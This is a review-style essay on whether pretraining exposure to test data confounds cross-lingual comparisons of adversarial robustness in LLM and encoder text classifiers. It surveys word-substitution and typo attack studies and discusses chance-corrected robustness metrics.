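# Pretraining-data exposure as a confound in cross-lingual evaluations of large language model classifiers

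## The claim and its rival explanations

A text classifier assigns each text one label from a fixed set, such as positive or negative for a review. Large language models can do this in many languages, and researchers test how easily small edits to a text make them answer wrongly. Some comparisons find that models are easier to fool in languages that make up more of their training data, the opposite of what one would expect. In *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data*, Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi (2025) inserted real typing errors from Wikipedia's edit history into XNLI, a test in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. XLM-R, a multilingual model whose training text was 12.14% English and 0.81% Hindi, lost 9.58 points of accuracy in English and 3.49 in Hindi.

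The model may be more resilient in Hindi, or its training data may have included the test sentences or their English originals. The test may also have been harsher in English, since the errors affected about 14% of the English words and 9% of the Hindi ones. Scaling the Hindi loss up in proportion gives roughly 5.3 points, so this difference explains part of the gap but probably not all of it. The pattern is also not universal. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026), the gap between high- and low-resource languages widened as the corruption grew worse.

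### How a language model comes to classify text

A language model is a network with a very large number of adjustable values. Pretraining sets these values by having the network predict missing pieces of text, while an algorithm adjusts the values to make the correct predictions more likely. Most large language models (LLMs) predict the next word or word fragment, whereas encoders such as XLM-R predict masked words anywhere in a passage. The text comes largely from the web. XLM-R's developers, for example, used 2.5 terabytes of filtered web pages in about 100 languages. Any test sets on such pages become part of the training data unless someone filters them out.

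An LLM classifier is an LLM that assigns a label to a text, by prompting or after fine-tuning. Prompting needs no further training. The user supplies an instruction and the text, the model produces words, and a program maps the words to a label, as *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) describes. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) ended their instruction with a choice of one-word answers and, for models they ran themselves, took the word with the highest probability as the prediction. Fine-tuning continues the training on labelled examples. The fine-tuned LLMs in *On the Effectiveness and Limitations of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), a study of offensive language in Danish, still produce words. The standard encoder classifier instead has an extra layer that turns the encoder's internal representation of the text into one score per label, and this layer must be trained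 on labelled examples. A prompted LLM and a fine-tuned XLM-R therefore differ in task-specific training as well as in size and pretraining text.

An adversarial example is a text edited so that its correct label stays the same but the classifier's answer changes. For example, replacing "lovely" with "charming" in the review "The soup arrived hot and the waiter was lovely" might change a classifier's answer from "positive" to "negative". An attack is a procedure that searches for such edits. One attack, TextFooler, deletes each word in turn to see which deletions change the classifier's scores most. It then tries near-synonyms for those words, starting with the most influential, until the classifier's answer changes. *Beyond Weaponization* (Lent, 2025) extended TextFooler from English to 70 languages. Random typing errors, like those in the Hindi comparison, are a milder test because they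 involve no search.

A lower-resource language is one with little digital text or labelled data. Many researchers use a scale by Joshi and colleagues (2020) that runs from class 0, for languages with almost no data, to class 5, but the terms "high-resource" and "low-resource" are often used more loosely. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) counts Swahili and Hindi as high-resource, whereas *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) puts Swahili in its low-resource group. The Danish study treats Danish as low-resource. The phrase "more robust in a low-resource language" therefore means little unless the reader knows which language it refers to and how that language was classified.

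### Two claims that look like one

The cross-language claim is that an LLM is more robust in language L than in English. The relative claim is that the LLM's advantage over a fine-tuned encoder is larger in L than in English. Let D stand for the accuracy a classifier loses under attack. The cross-language claim is then

D(LLM, L) < D(LLM, English)

and the relative claim is

D(encoder, L) − D(LLM, L) > D(encoder, English) − D(LLM, English).

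Either can hold without the other, as two invented cases show (points of accuracy lost under attack):

| Case | Encoder, English | LLM, English | Encoder, L | LLM, L | Claim that holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 10 | 35 | 15 | relative only |
| B | 20 | 10 | 10 | 6 | cross-language only |

In case A, the LLM is easier to fool in L than in English. Its advantage over the encoder grows from 10 points to 20 only because the encoder gets worse by even more. Reporting case A as "LLMs are especially robust in L" would therefore be wrong.

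The claims also have different weaknesses. The cross-language claim compares different texts under different edits, so a poor translation or a weak attack in L directly affects the result. The relative claim compares the two models on the same test in each language, so a flaw that lowers both scores by the same number of points cancels out, though less fully when an attack like TextFooler adapts its edits to each model. But this comparison also reflects every difference between the models, including their age. SIB-200, one of Lent's two test sets, dates from 2024, so a recent LLM could have seen its items with their labels in pretraining, while XLM-R, which dates from 2019–20, could not.

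### What could produce the result

Genuine resilience would mean that something in the model's design or training method keeps its answers stable on unseen edited texts. The evidence that size provides this resilience is weak. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* covers several classification tasks and finds that, without explicit safety training, larger models are not consistently more robust. Among the five sizes of mT5 that Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues tested, the largest lost the least performance on average, but the smallest lost the second least. Pretraining on more languages might also help. Glot500, pretrained on 511 languages, matched or beat a larger version of XLM-R in some of Lent's lower-resource tests. Neither size nor language coverage explains why the same model would be more resilient in the language with less pretraining data.

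Most discussion of contamination, the presence of test items in the training data, reflects a suspicion of recall. On this explanation, the model was trained on the item and retains enough of it to label an edited version correctly. Storing an item is not sufficient for this. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) uses an older distinction between memorisation, the ability to reproduce a test item, and exploitation, the ability to classify it correctly because of the exposure. If recall protects against edits, items in the training data should lose less accuracy than absent ones. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis made 80 such comparisons in English, sorting items by whether their source sentence appeared in a public pretraining corpus. Only seven showed a reliable difference, and the direction varied among them. This is evidence against recall as a general explanation, though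 it leaves other languages untested.

Recall could explain the cross-language claim in this way only if it protected accuracy more in L than in English, which would be odd because English test material is usually copied more widely. Contamination of the English test could also make the model look resilient in Hindi, because recall that depends on exact wording may fail at the first edit. Heavy exposure in English would then raise accuracy on the unedited English items, the attack would remove that gain, and English would show the larger drop.

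General multilingual knowledge is a third possible explanation. A model pretrained on plenty of text in L has been exposed to the synonyms, inflections and common misspellings that an attacker is likely to try, and it may transfer more from related languages. This fits the relative claim well, because the LLM's extra text should matter most where XLM-R had little, but it fits the cross-language claim badly. In *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap*, da Silva and Eicher (2026) gave five models the same questions about the same articles and varied only the language of the article. Answers scored about 17% lower than with the English text, and the loss was larger in lower-resource classes. The loss remained for articles published after the models' training cut-offs. They did not test attacks, but there is no evident reason for a model to be more robust to attack in a language it understands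 less well.

The remaining rival explanation is a floor effect, a measurement problem in which accuracy drops only slightly because it was near chance to begin with. With three equally common labels, a classifier that is 36% accurate can lose only about three points before it reaches chance. *Beyond Clean Accuracy* (2026) warns against treating such a model's small drop as useful robustness. The same problem occurs in safety testing, where *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports models that looked safe in low-resource languages because they failed to understand the harmful request. A floor effect does not explain the Hindi result, because XLM-R's accuracy there started at 74%.

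Weak attacks are harder to rule out as an explanation. Lent's TextFooler attack flipped 44% of the smaller XLM-R's correct answers on SIB-200 in lower-resource languages, while a cruder attack, which translated each text into Zulu and back, flipped 14%. This 30-point difference is twice the gap between Lent's lower- and high-resource groups under TextFooler. Missing tools can also affect the figure. Poor synonym lists can lower it by leaving the attacker fewer edits to try, while the lack of a grammar or meaning check can raise it by letting through edits that a stricter English attack would reject.

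Three changes to the test would tell these explanations apart. The entries give what should happen to the apparent advantage in L.

| Explanation | New, unseen test items | Encoder pretrained on the same text as the LLM | Equal attacks, accuracy well above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resilience from design or training method | stays | stays | stays |
| Recall of test items | disappears | shrinks | stays on the old items |
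| Multilingual knowledge | stays | shrinks | stays |
| Measurement artefact | stays if the flaw stays | stays if the flaw stays | disappears |

The middle column applies only to the relative claim. The first column also needs a caveat, because new items can repeat an old benchmark's wording patterns. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis wrote new English items, some in the style of MNLI (the English source of XNLI) and some without its telltale wording. None of the eight LLMs tested had seen either set. After all nouns were removed from the items, they kept 50–75% of their above-chance performance on the MNLI-style items and 37–57% on the others. Part of the remaining performance came from a cue in how annotators phrase things, and an author who tested only the MNLI-style items would have mistaken it for the models' ability.

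### A ladder of exposure

A confound is a factor that differs between the conditions under comparison and also affects the outcome, so that its effect passes for the effect of something else. Pretraining exposure, meaning any contact during pretraining with the test items or related text, is a confound when it differs between languages or between models. It comes in degrees, from closest to most remote:

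1. **The labelled test item.** Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, found at least 49.5% of one logic benchmark's test set, word for word, in data for a later training stage of the open model Olmo 3.
2. **The item without its label.** Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched an Olmo pretraining corpus for the longer sentences that annotators had written for MNLI and a harder successor, ANLI. Only 1–4% turned up.
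3. **The source text.** The same search found the source passages for 72% of the items in ANLI's first round, which draws on Wikipedia. The filtering procedure in *Olmo 3* (2025) explicitly tries to separate text derived from a test item from the material the item came from. Lent's two test sets consist of Bible verses and Wikimedia articles, both widely available online.
4. **A translation.** *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) cites evidence that models recall English content when prompted in other languages, and that training on translated test items raises scores on the English originals. *When Flores Bloomz Wrong* (2026) finds that memorised sentences in a target language improve translation into it from many source languages.
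5. **The same domain or style.** Topic alone may do little: Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the texts closest to a reasoning benchmark that were not duplicates of its items, and accuracy barely moved. Style can matter more. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), an untuned model scored about five points lower on Greek maths problems by a machine translator than on a human-translated set. Versions fine-tuned on text from the same translator family showed no such loss, although the problems were new to them.
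6. **The language itself.** Even this needs checking. An audit in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* found that 1.54% of the sampled lines in a nominally Swahili corpus were English. Its researchers judged the stray text in their better-resourced corpora too sparse to explain the cross-lingual ability they observed, but they treated the larger amounts in four low-resource corpora, the Swahili one included, as a caveat to part of their results.

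Contamination here means only exposure to the test item itself, with or without its label. It is cross-lingual when exposure to a test item in one language changes the score in another. The types of exposure are ordered by how close they are to the test item, but closer exposure does not necessarily have a larger effect. In some of Spiesberger and colleagues' experiments, reworded versions of test items raised scores about as much as exact copies did.

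### Is multilingual knowledge a confound?

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) write in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, "What's an unfair advantage for some may be the feature of others." For example, a newspaper that wants to filter abusive comments in Swahili needs to know whether the filter will still work next month, when commenters misspell or reword their abuse. If it does because the model saw a lot of Swahili in pretraining, that is what the newspaper is paying for, and it would make no sense to subtract the effect.

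The newspaper's editor still cannot count every kind of exposure as ability. Next month's comments will be in Swahili, but they will not be Bible verses or appear in the test set. For a user, exposure counts as ability only to the extent that it also helps the model with the texts the user needs classified. Knowledge of the language therefore counts, recall of test items does not, and familiarity with a domain counts only if the benchmark resembles the newspaper's comments.

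If an LLM resists attack better than an encoder but was also trained on far more Swahili text, a researcher cannot tell whether the advantage comes from that text or from the LLM's architecture or training method. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues show how large the effect of training data can be, even without cheating. Across 56 models, those trained after November 2023 beat older ones by about 7 points on a knowledge test and 19 on a maths test, at equal pretraining compute. The difference nearly disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned every model on the same task data.

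Comparing models together with their training data is fair, since nobody deploys an architecture without its data, provided the conclusion is also about the combination. Such a comparison gives no reason to expect the next LLM, with less Swahili in its corpus, to do as well. Equal fine-tuning is only a partial remedy, because it would give the LLM and XLM-R the same task-specific training but leave the difference in their Swahili pretraining. To adjust for that difference, a researcher must at least know its size, and none of the eight closed models whose releases Uppadhyay and colleagues audited came with a breakdown of its training text by language.

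## What published comparisons across languages have found

XLM-R's performance dropped less in Hindi than in English under random typing errors, but this is one result for one model. Most other comparisons show the opposite or no clear difference. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025), for example, English had one of the smallest drops in all three model families. The few exceptions are small differences on Bible text and some results in Thai and Greek for two prompted LLMs. None of the studies behind these exceptions tested whether the test material was in the models' pretraining data.

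### Word substitution in 70 languages

The largest attack study, by Lent, covers 70 languages, which it sorts by Joshi and colleagues' scale into 8 high-resource (class 5), 33 medium-resource (classes 3 and 4) and 29 low-resource (classes 1 and 2). In each language, Lent fine-tuned topic classifiers from eight pretrained models. Four are small monolingual Goldfish models, pretrained on 5 megabytes, 10 megabytes, 100 megabytes or 1 gigabyte of text. The other four are multilingual encoders: mBERT, two sizes of XLM-R, and Glot500. The largest model, XLM-R large, has 560 million parameters. None of the eight is a prompted LLM, so the study covers only the encoder side of any comparison between encoders and LLMs.

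The classifiers sorted Bible verses into six topics (Taxi1500) or Wikimedia sentences into seven (SIB-200). Both datasets are small, with 860 and 701 training items respectively. Lent then attacked every development and test item that a classifier had labelled correctly, about 134 per classifier on average, and repeated the whole procedure with three random seeds. The attack success rate measures the share of those correct answers that become wrong after the edit, so a lower rate means a more robust classifier.

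For a text x with correct label y, TextFooler scores the importance of a word w as

I(w) = P(y | x) − P(y | x without w),

where P is the probability that the classifier gives to the label. If deleting the word is enough to change the answer, the formula also adds the rise in the probability of the new, wrong label. The later steps of the English attack rely on tools that most languages lack, and Lent had to replace or drop them:

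| Step | English TextFooler | Lent's version |
|---|---|---|
| Words to rank | all except very common function words | all words |
| Replacement candidates | up to 50, from word vectors built for finding synonyms, similarity at least 0.7 | up to 50, from general-purpose FastText vectors, similarity at least 0.6 |
| Grammar check | replacement must be the same part of speech | none |
| Choice among successful edits | the one closest in meaning to the original | the first one that changes the answer |

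The attack changed about 14% of the words on average, close to the figure for the English original. But FastText places words near each other when they occur in similar contexts, and "hot" shares contexts with "cold" as much as with "warm". An edit can therefore change what the text is about, in which case the classifier is right to change its answer.

To find out how often this happens, Lent had proficient speakers of eight languages judge ten edited SIB-200 sentences each. The original label still held for 75 of the 80 sentences. In one of the other five, the edit replaced "people" with "tourists", which made a science sentence fit the travel label as well. Only 29 of the 80 were both fluent and grammatical, and the annotators reported wrong inflections, noise and some antonyms. The check included no Bible text, and only 20 of its sentences were in languages from Lent's low-resource group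 (Haitian Creole and Norwegian).

Lent's second attack translates text into Zulu and back using NLLB, an open translation model. The damage depends on how well NLLB handles the language, which has nothing to do with the classifier.

### Two test sets, two patterns

These are the attack success rates for XLM-R large, with standard deviations, across the 45 languages included in all eight models' pretraining data.

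| Attack and test set | Low-resource | Medium-resource | High-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, Bible text (Taxi1500) | 0.58 ± 0.15 | 0.64 ± 0.11 | 0.58 ± 0.14 |
| TextFooler, Wikimedia text (SIB-200) | 0.39 ± 0.08 | 0.34 ± 0.05 | 0.26 ± 0.11 |
| Zulu round trip, Bible text | 0.20 ± 0.05 | 0.23 ± 0.11 | 0.18 ± 0.08 |
| Zulu round trip, Wikimedia text | 0.13 ± 0.02 | 0.15 ± 0.05 | 0.11 ± 0.03 |

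On Wikimedia text, TextFooler's success rate was 13 points higher in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, and all eight models were easier to fool in the low-resource languages. On Bible text, XLM-R large was equally easy to fool in both groups, while five of the other seven models were harder to fool in the low-resource languages, by 2 to 8 points. All eight models were easiest to fool in medium-resource languages on Bible text.

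If the standard deviations describe the spread between languages, as seems likely, the 13-point gap on SIB-200 is about 2.6 standard errors. The five reversed gaps on Bible text are each less than one standard error. So the gap on Wikimedia text (SIB-200) is probably real, and the Bible result is best read as no difference. Someone who quoted only the Bible figures could still accurately report that most of the models were more robust in low-resource languages.

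XLM-R large classified 88% of the unedited test items correctly in the low-resource languages and 89% in the other two groups, so differences in initial accuracy do not explain the Wikimedia gap. Edits that changed the true label are not enough to explain it either. Even if one in seven successful low-resource attacks had changed the true label and no successful high-resource attack had, the low-resource rate would fall from 0.39 to about 0.33, still above the high-resource rate of 0.26.

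A bigger concern is which languages are in each group. Going by Lent's list of the languages each model covers, the eight low-resource entries in the table are Marathi, Gujarati, Kannada, Kyrgyz, Malayalam, Telugu and two entries for Norwegian, both tested on the same Bokmål texts. Norwegian has plenty of digital text, and its close relative Danish is in the medium group. When all 70 languages are included, except those absent from each model's pretraining, XLM-R large's low-resource rate on SIB-200 rises from 0.39 to 0.53, while the high-resource rate is 0.24. On Bible text, where the groups had tied, the low-resource group does slightly worse, at 0.62 against 0.59. These wider averages are harder to interpret because accuracy on the unedited SIB-200 items also drops to 79% in the low-resource group.

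The Goldfish models allow a rough check on the explanation that models resist attack better in languages with more pretraining text. Goldfish models of a given size have nominally the same amount of text in every language, yet the one-gigabyte models show a SIB-200 gap of 16 points (0.50 against 0.34), slightly larger than XLM-R large's. The quantity of pretraining text therefore cannot be the whole cause. The quality and subject matter of that text still vary between languages, as does the quality of the FastText vectors that supply the attack's replacements. Adding related languages to the pretraining data did not reliably help, since the three models Lent tried that were built for the languages of a region or family, such as IndicBERT for India, did not consistently beat monolingual models of similar size.

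Exposure could have contributed to the contrast between the two test sets. For example, the Bible may make up a larger share of the available text in a small language than in English, which would give models more exposure to the test verses in languages with little text. Lent did not check for this and expects some contamination in the experiments. The contrast may also have a simpler explanation, such as task difficulty. XLM-R large was only about 71% accurate on the Bible items to begin with, and classifiers tend to be less confident in their correct answers on hard tasks, which makes those answers easier to overturn.

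### Smaller losses after training in a larger language

*Cross-Lingual Transfer Robustness to Lower-Resource Languages on Adversarial Datasets* (Manafi and Krishnaswamy, 2024), an earlier study of the same kind of encoder, paired larger languages with smaller ones that share vocabulary with them, such as Spanish with Asturian and Arabic with Persian. It fine-tuned models on either the smaller language (native training) or its larger partner (transfer), and always tested them in the smaller language. The study is sometimes taken as evidence that training on high-resource data makes models more robust.

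One task was to find the names of people, places and organisations in a text. The harshest edit replaced both the names and the words around them with words that were absent from the fine-tuning data. Natively trained models lost about 17 points of F1, a score that penalises both missed names and false alarms, while transferred models lost about 4. The second task, choosing the right title for a Wikipedia section from four options, was closer to ordinary classification. Transferred models had no such advantage on this task. With mBERT, both natively trained and transferred models lost between 5 and 6 points. With XLM-R, transferred models lost 9.5 points and natively trained models lost 7.6.

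The result on names looks less impressive next to the starting scores. On the Persian test, the attack lowered mBERT's score from 90.3 to 56.7 when the model was trained on Persian, and from 45.0 to 44.9 when it was trained on Arabic. The Arabic-trained version was still nearly 12 points worse after the attack. The edits also seem to have been milder for the transferred models, because they targeted words that the test file shared with the fine-tuning data, and a Persian test file shares more words with Persian training data than with Arabic.

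Manafi and Krishnaswamy conclude that the models rely partly on memorised words. Exposure can make a model look fragile in this way, but the exposure here came from fine-tuning, where the researchers could measure the overlap. They did not measure the encoders' exposure during pretraining.

### Prompted models and the Thai results

For prompted LLMs, the closest published test is in *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (Ioannou, Shiamishis and colleagues, 2025). The paper mostly covers legal texts but includes XNLI in English, Spanish, French, Bulgarian, Greek and Thai. Each XNLI sentence pair is labeled "entailment" if the second sentence follows from the first, "contradiction" if it cannot be true given the first, and "neutral" otherwise. The paper's attack replaced about 15% of the words with alternatives proposed by a BERT model for that language.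 Unlike TextFooler, it does not search for the edits that most reduce a particular classifier's performance.

LLaMA 3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, answered 300 items in each language 30 times, and the researchers scored its most frequent answer to each. Before the attack, its accuracy was 52% in English, 47% in Bulgarian, 45% in Greek, 43% in French, 41% in Spanish and 34% in Thai. Under attack, the model was most robust in English. But its accuracy fell proportionally less in Greek and Thai than in Spanish and French, which surprised the researchers because Spanish and French have far more text and are closer to English.

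LLaMA's accuracy in Thai was near chance before the attack because it almost always answered "entailment", so the Thai figure is not evidence of resilience. A classifier that gives every text the same answer has an accuracy drop and an attack success rate of zero, because no edit changes its answer. Other measures of stability are equally misleading here. Across the 30 runs, the margin between the most frequent answer and the second most frequent was wider in Thai than in any other language, even though the model was wrong most often in Thai.

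LLaMA's accuracy in Greek started slightly above its accuracy in French and Spanish, so it had more room to fall, yet it fell less. This is only weak evidence for the pattern, because an accuracy of 45% on 300 items has a standard error of almost 3 points, and a different BERT model chose the replacements in each language. Greek doesn't fit the pattern either when compared with English, where the model was most robust.

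Before the attack, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash was much more accurate on XNLI, scoring 73% in English and Spanish, 70% in Greek, 69% in French, 67% in Bulgarian and 56% in Thai over 25 runs on 200 items. After the attack, all six accuracies were within 4 points of one another. English accuracy had started 17 points above Thai, so it must have fallen by at least 13 points more than Thai accuracy did. By the definition used in the cross-language claim, Gemini was more robust in Thai than in English.

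Yet the model's Thai answers were the least stable. On average, only 67% of the runs on an attacked Thai item agreed with the most common answer, while English was the most stable language on every measure. In most languages other than Thai, the attacked model answered "neutral" to nearly everything. Ioannou and colleagues interpret this as the model choosing a safe answer when uncertain. Another possible explanation is that the attack changed the correct answers, because a BERT model proposes replacement words that fit the context but may not preserve the meaning. If an edit turns "a man is playing a guitar" into "a man is playing a game", a second sentence about music no longer follows from it, and "neutral" may be correct. The researchers report no human check of the labels after the attack, so part of the English loss could be correct answers marked wrong.

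The same model also took XQuAD, a test of answering questions about a short passage. This is not classification, but a model cannot do well on it by repeating one label. Here the attack replaced 30% of the words, and another LLM graded the answers from 1 to 5:

| Language | Before attack | After attack | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.94 | 3.88 | 1.06 |
| Thai | 4.74 | 4.13 | 0.61 |
| Turkish | 4.61 | 3.52 | 1.09 |

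Thai started from a high score and lost the least of the three languages, which makes this the best published example of the pattern in a prompted LLM. The Turkish result counts against a general rule about languages with less text than English. Attack strength is also hard to match in Thai, because its script does not separate words with spaces, and the study does not report how many words changed in each language. XNLI and XQuAD had both been public for years when Gemini 1.5 Flash appeared in 2024, so part of the larger English loss could come from lost recall of the exact English wording, which the study did not test.

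Another attack in the same work gave the opposite result. Adding random characters did not change the accuracy of the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash on English multiple-choice law questions but lowered it by 4 points on German ones. So even within one family of models, the direction of the difference between languages depends on the task, the attack and the languages compared.

### Small encoders against LLMs

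Testing the relative claim, that an LLM's advantage over an encoder is larger in a lower-resource language, requires comparing both kinds of model under the same attack in at least two languages. No study here does that. Three compare the two kinds of model, and in all three the encoders perform better, at least after fine-tuning on data like the test set.

Only one of the three includes an attack. Krasnodębska, Seweryn and colleagues (2025), in *PL-Guard*, built a Polish test of 900 prompts and LLM responses for classifiers that separate safe text from unsafe. They then made a noisy copy with between 1 and 20 errors per text, such as typing slips, missing accents and the misreadings typical of scanned documents. HerBERT, a small encoder pretrained on Polish, competed after fine-tuning with OpenAI's prompted GPT models. The scores are macro-F1, which averages F1 over the labels so that a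 common label cannot dominate, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Model | Clean text | Noisy text | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| HerBERT, fine-tuned on the authors' Polish data only | 0.927 | 0.913 | −0.014 |
| HerBERT, with two further training sets | 0.935 | 0.879 | −0.056 |
| GPT-4o-mini, category names only | 0.826 | 0.792 | −0.034 |
| GPT-4o-mini, with category definitions | 0.859 | 0.803 | −0.056 |
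| GPT-4.1, one example per category | 0.841 | 0.542 | −0.299 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, one example per category | 0.437 | 0.460 | +0.023 |

Every version of HerBERT scored higher than GPT-4o-mini on noisy text, but whether noise also lowered its score less depended on the training data. The version fine-tuned only on the new Polish data lost less than GPT-4o-mini with any prompt. The version with the most training data lost as much as GPT-4o-mini when the prompt included definitions, and more when it didn't. GPT-4.1-nano appeared to improve under noise because its score on clean text matched that of a classifier that always answers "unsafe". LLaMA looked stable in Thai for the same reason.

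Recall of the test items probably does not explain any of these scores, because the items were new. HerBERT had another advantage, since its fine-tuning examples came from the same collection and annotators as the test. The noise was only in Polish, so the study ranks models within one language and cannot show whether HerBERT's lead would be larger or smaller in English.

Encoders can outperform LLMs by a wide margin on clean text. *When Scale Meets Diversity* (Shcharbakova, Anikina et al., 2025) tested models on X-Fact, a collection of claims in 25 languages with seven grades of truthfulness. XLM-R, with 270 million parameters, reached a macro-F1 of 57.7%. The researchers tried both prompting and fine-tuning with LLMs of 7 to 12 billion parameters, but the best reached 16.9%. The study did not test adversarial attacks, which would have revealed little about the LLMs because their scores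 were already close to or below the 14% or so expected from random guessing among seven equally common labels.

The third comparison, *BLUFF* (Lucas, Murtagh-White and colleagues, 2026), is much broader. It covers true and false news items in 78 languages, 20 of them well resourced and 58 not. After fine-tuning on all the languages together, XLM-R separated real from fake news with a macro-F1 of 94.3% in the well-resourced group and 94.2% in the less-resourced group. The prompted models, none larger than 8 billion parameters, mostly scored between 40% and 65%. On a harder version of the task with eight labels, nearly all of them scored below the 12.5% expected from guessing.

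Llama-3.1-8B, one of the prompted models, scored higher in the lower-resource group than in the well-resourced one. The scores were 61.4% and 54.4% with an English prompt, and the gap was about 6 points with a prompt in the language of the article. Some of the texts were fakes written by LLMs, but none had been attacked. The scores therefore do not measure how much an edit would lower accuracy, but they show that a lower-resource advantage can exist before any attack. A researcher who tested only edited texts could mistake that advantage for robustness.

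The encoders' lead in *BLUFF* also depends heavily on familiar data. When Lucas and colleagues tested the fine-tuned encoders on news items from 28 outside sources, XLM-R's macro-F1 was 46.2% in well-resourced languages and 53.7% in lower-resource ones. The lower-resource group again scored higher, but both scores are close to what guessing between two labels would achieve.

### Results for current models

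These studies are old by the standards of the field. The newest LLM that Ioannou and colleagues attacked is a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash from May 2025, and the newest in *PL-Guard* is GPT-4.1. No known study has attacked the frontier models of late 2026 as text classifiers and compared the results across languages. The small open models in *BLUFF* are a poor substitute because they cannot do the task in any language, so their results cannot be used to predict how a capable model would respond to edits.

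The closest evidence comes from mathematics. *MGSM-Pro* (2026) changes the names and numbers in maths word problems and measures the relative loss of accuracy. Every model tested lost more in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. Gemini 3.0 Flash, the most recent model named, was more robust than Gemini 2.5 Flash, so robustness seems to be improving between generations. Model size alone did not predict robustness consistently across model families. Changing a number also changes the correct answer, so the benchmark tests whether a model can redo the calculation, which is a different problem from the one a classifier faces under attack. Still, the result gives no reason to expect newer models to be more robust in languages where they have less training text.

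The table sets out the classification studies, together with the XQuAD test. "Exposure" refers to contact with the test material in pretraining.

| Study | Models | Task | Direction of the effect | Exposure checked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lent, Wikimedia text | eight fine-tuned models, monolingual and multilingual | topic | more robust in high-resource languages | no |
| Lent, Bible text | the same eight | topic | no clear difference | no |
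| Manafi and Krishnaswamy | fine-tuned mBERT and XLM-R | finding names; choosing titles | training in the larger language reduced losses on names but not on titles | no, only overlap with the fine-tuning data |
| Ioannou and colleagues, XNLI | prompted LLaMA 3.2-3B | inference between sentences | most robust in English; smaller losses in Greek and Thai than in Spanish and French, with Thai at chance | no |
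| Ioannou and colleagues, XNLI | prompted Gemini 1.5 Flash | inference between sentences | smaller loss in Thai than in English, but less stable answers | no |
| Ioannou and colleagues, XQuAD | prompted Gemini 1.5 Flash | question answering | smaller loss in Thai than in English; Turkish about the same as English | no |
| Krasnodębska and colleagues | fine-tuned HerBERT, prompted GPT models and others | safety of Polish text | one language only; HerBERT best on noisy text | no, but the test items were new |
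| Shcharbakova and colleagues | XLM-R, mT5 and three LLMs | truthfulness of claims | no attack; XLM-R far ahead on clean text | none mentioned in the abstract |
| Lucas and colleagues | fine-tuned encoders, prompted LLMs up to 8 billion parameters | real or fake news | no before-and-after attack; encoders ahead in both language groups | not in the main experiments |

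## Measuring adversarial robustness so that languages can be compared

The choice of measure can decide which of two languages looks sturdier. Take a test of N items. A classifier gets C₀ of them right before the attack and C₁ right after it, and F of the originally correct answers turn wrong. Researchers commonly report some of these figures:

- clean accuracy = C₀ / N
- accuracy under attack = C₁ / N
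- absolute drop = (C₀ − C₁) / N
- relative drop = (C₀ − C₁) / C₀
- attack success rate = F / C₀

The relative drop equals the attack success rate when an attack edits only the items that the classifier got right, because no wrong answer can then become right. Random typing errors go into every item, and some of them turn a wrong answer into a right one. Suppose that typing errors in a 200-item test reverse 15% of the right answers and 15% of the wrong ones for each of two classifiers, so both have an attack success rate of 0.15. The classifier that started with 160 right answers loses 24 and gains 6, a relative drop of 11%. The one that started with 80 loses 12 and gains 18, so its accuracy goes up.

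Edits to a text sometimes raise a model's accuracy by accident. Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, tested six LLMs on French texts with missing apostrophes, missing accents or typing errors. When they removed apostrophes from 160 product reviews, Qwen3-8B rated three more of them correctly than before. For edits of this kind, a report should give the attack success rate, the drop in accuracy and the number of wrong answers that became right.

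### An example with 200 items

None of these measures allows for guessing. With K equally common labels, guessing gives an expected accuracy of c = 1/K, and the usual correction rescales accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect classifier scores 1:

chance-corrected accuracy = (accuracy − c) / (1 − c)

In this invented example, a classifier sorts 200 texts per language into three equally common classes, and an attack then edits only the texts that the classifier got right. In language A, the classifier gets 160 texts right before the attack and 112 after. In language B, it gets 80 right before and 70 after.

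| Measure | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Accuracy under attack | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| Absolute drop | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Relative drop | 0.30 | 0.125 |
| Attack success rate | 0.30 | 0.125 |
| Chance-corrected accuracy, before | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Chance-corrected accuracy, after | 0.34 | 0.025 |
| Share of chance-corrected accuracy kept | 49% | 25% |

After the correction, the classifier keeps about half of its skill in A and a quarter in B, although the uncorrected measures of damage make it look much more robust in B.

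The classifier had too little skill in B for the test to show how much of that skill an attack would remove. Guessing on 200 items gives about 67 right answers, with a standard deviation of almost 7. The 80 right answers before the attack are only two standard deviations above that, and the 70 after it are only half a standard deviation above. The 25% is therefore a ratio of two small, noisy numbers, and it does not establish that the classifier is twice as fragile in B. It is sensible to leave B out of the ranking.

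The right value of c also depends on the labels. *Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models* (Chrabąszcz, Lorenc and Seweryn, 2025) includes a task of detecting cyberbullying in Polish tweets. One encoder, HerBERT, failed to learn the task and gave every tweet the same label, yet it was 86.6% accurate because most of the tweets are harmless. Setting c to 0.5 would make that classifier look skilled. Mistral-7B, an open LLM, scored 82% on the same tweets, which is lower than the score for labelling them all harmless. When labels are this uneven, c should be the share of the most common label. Another option is balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each label, on which a constant answer always scores 1/K.

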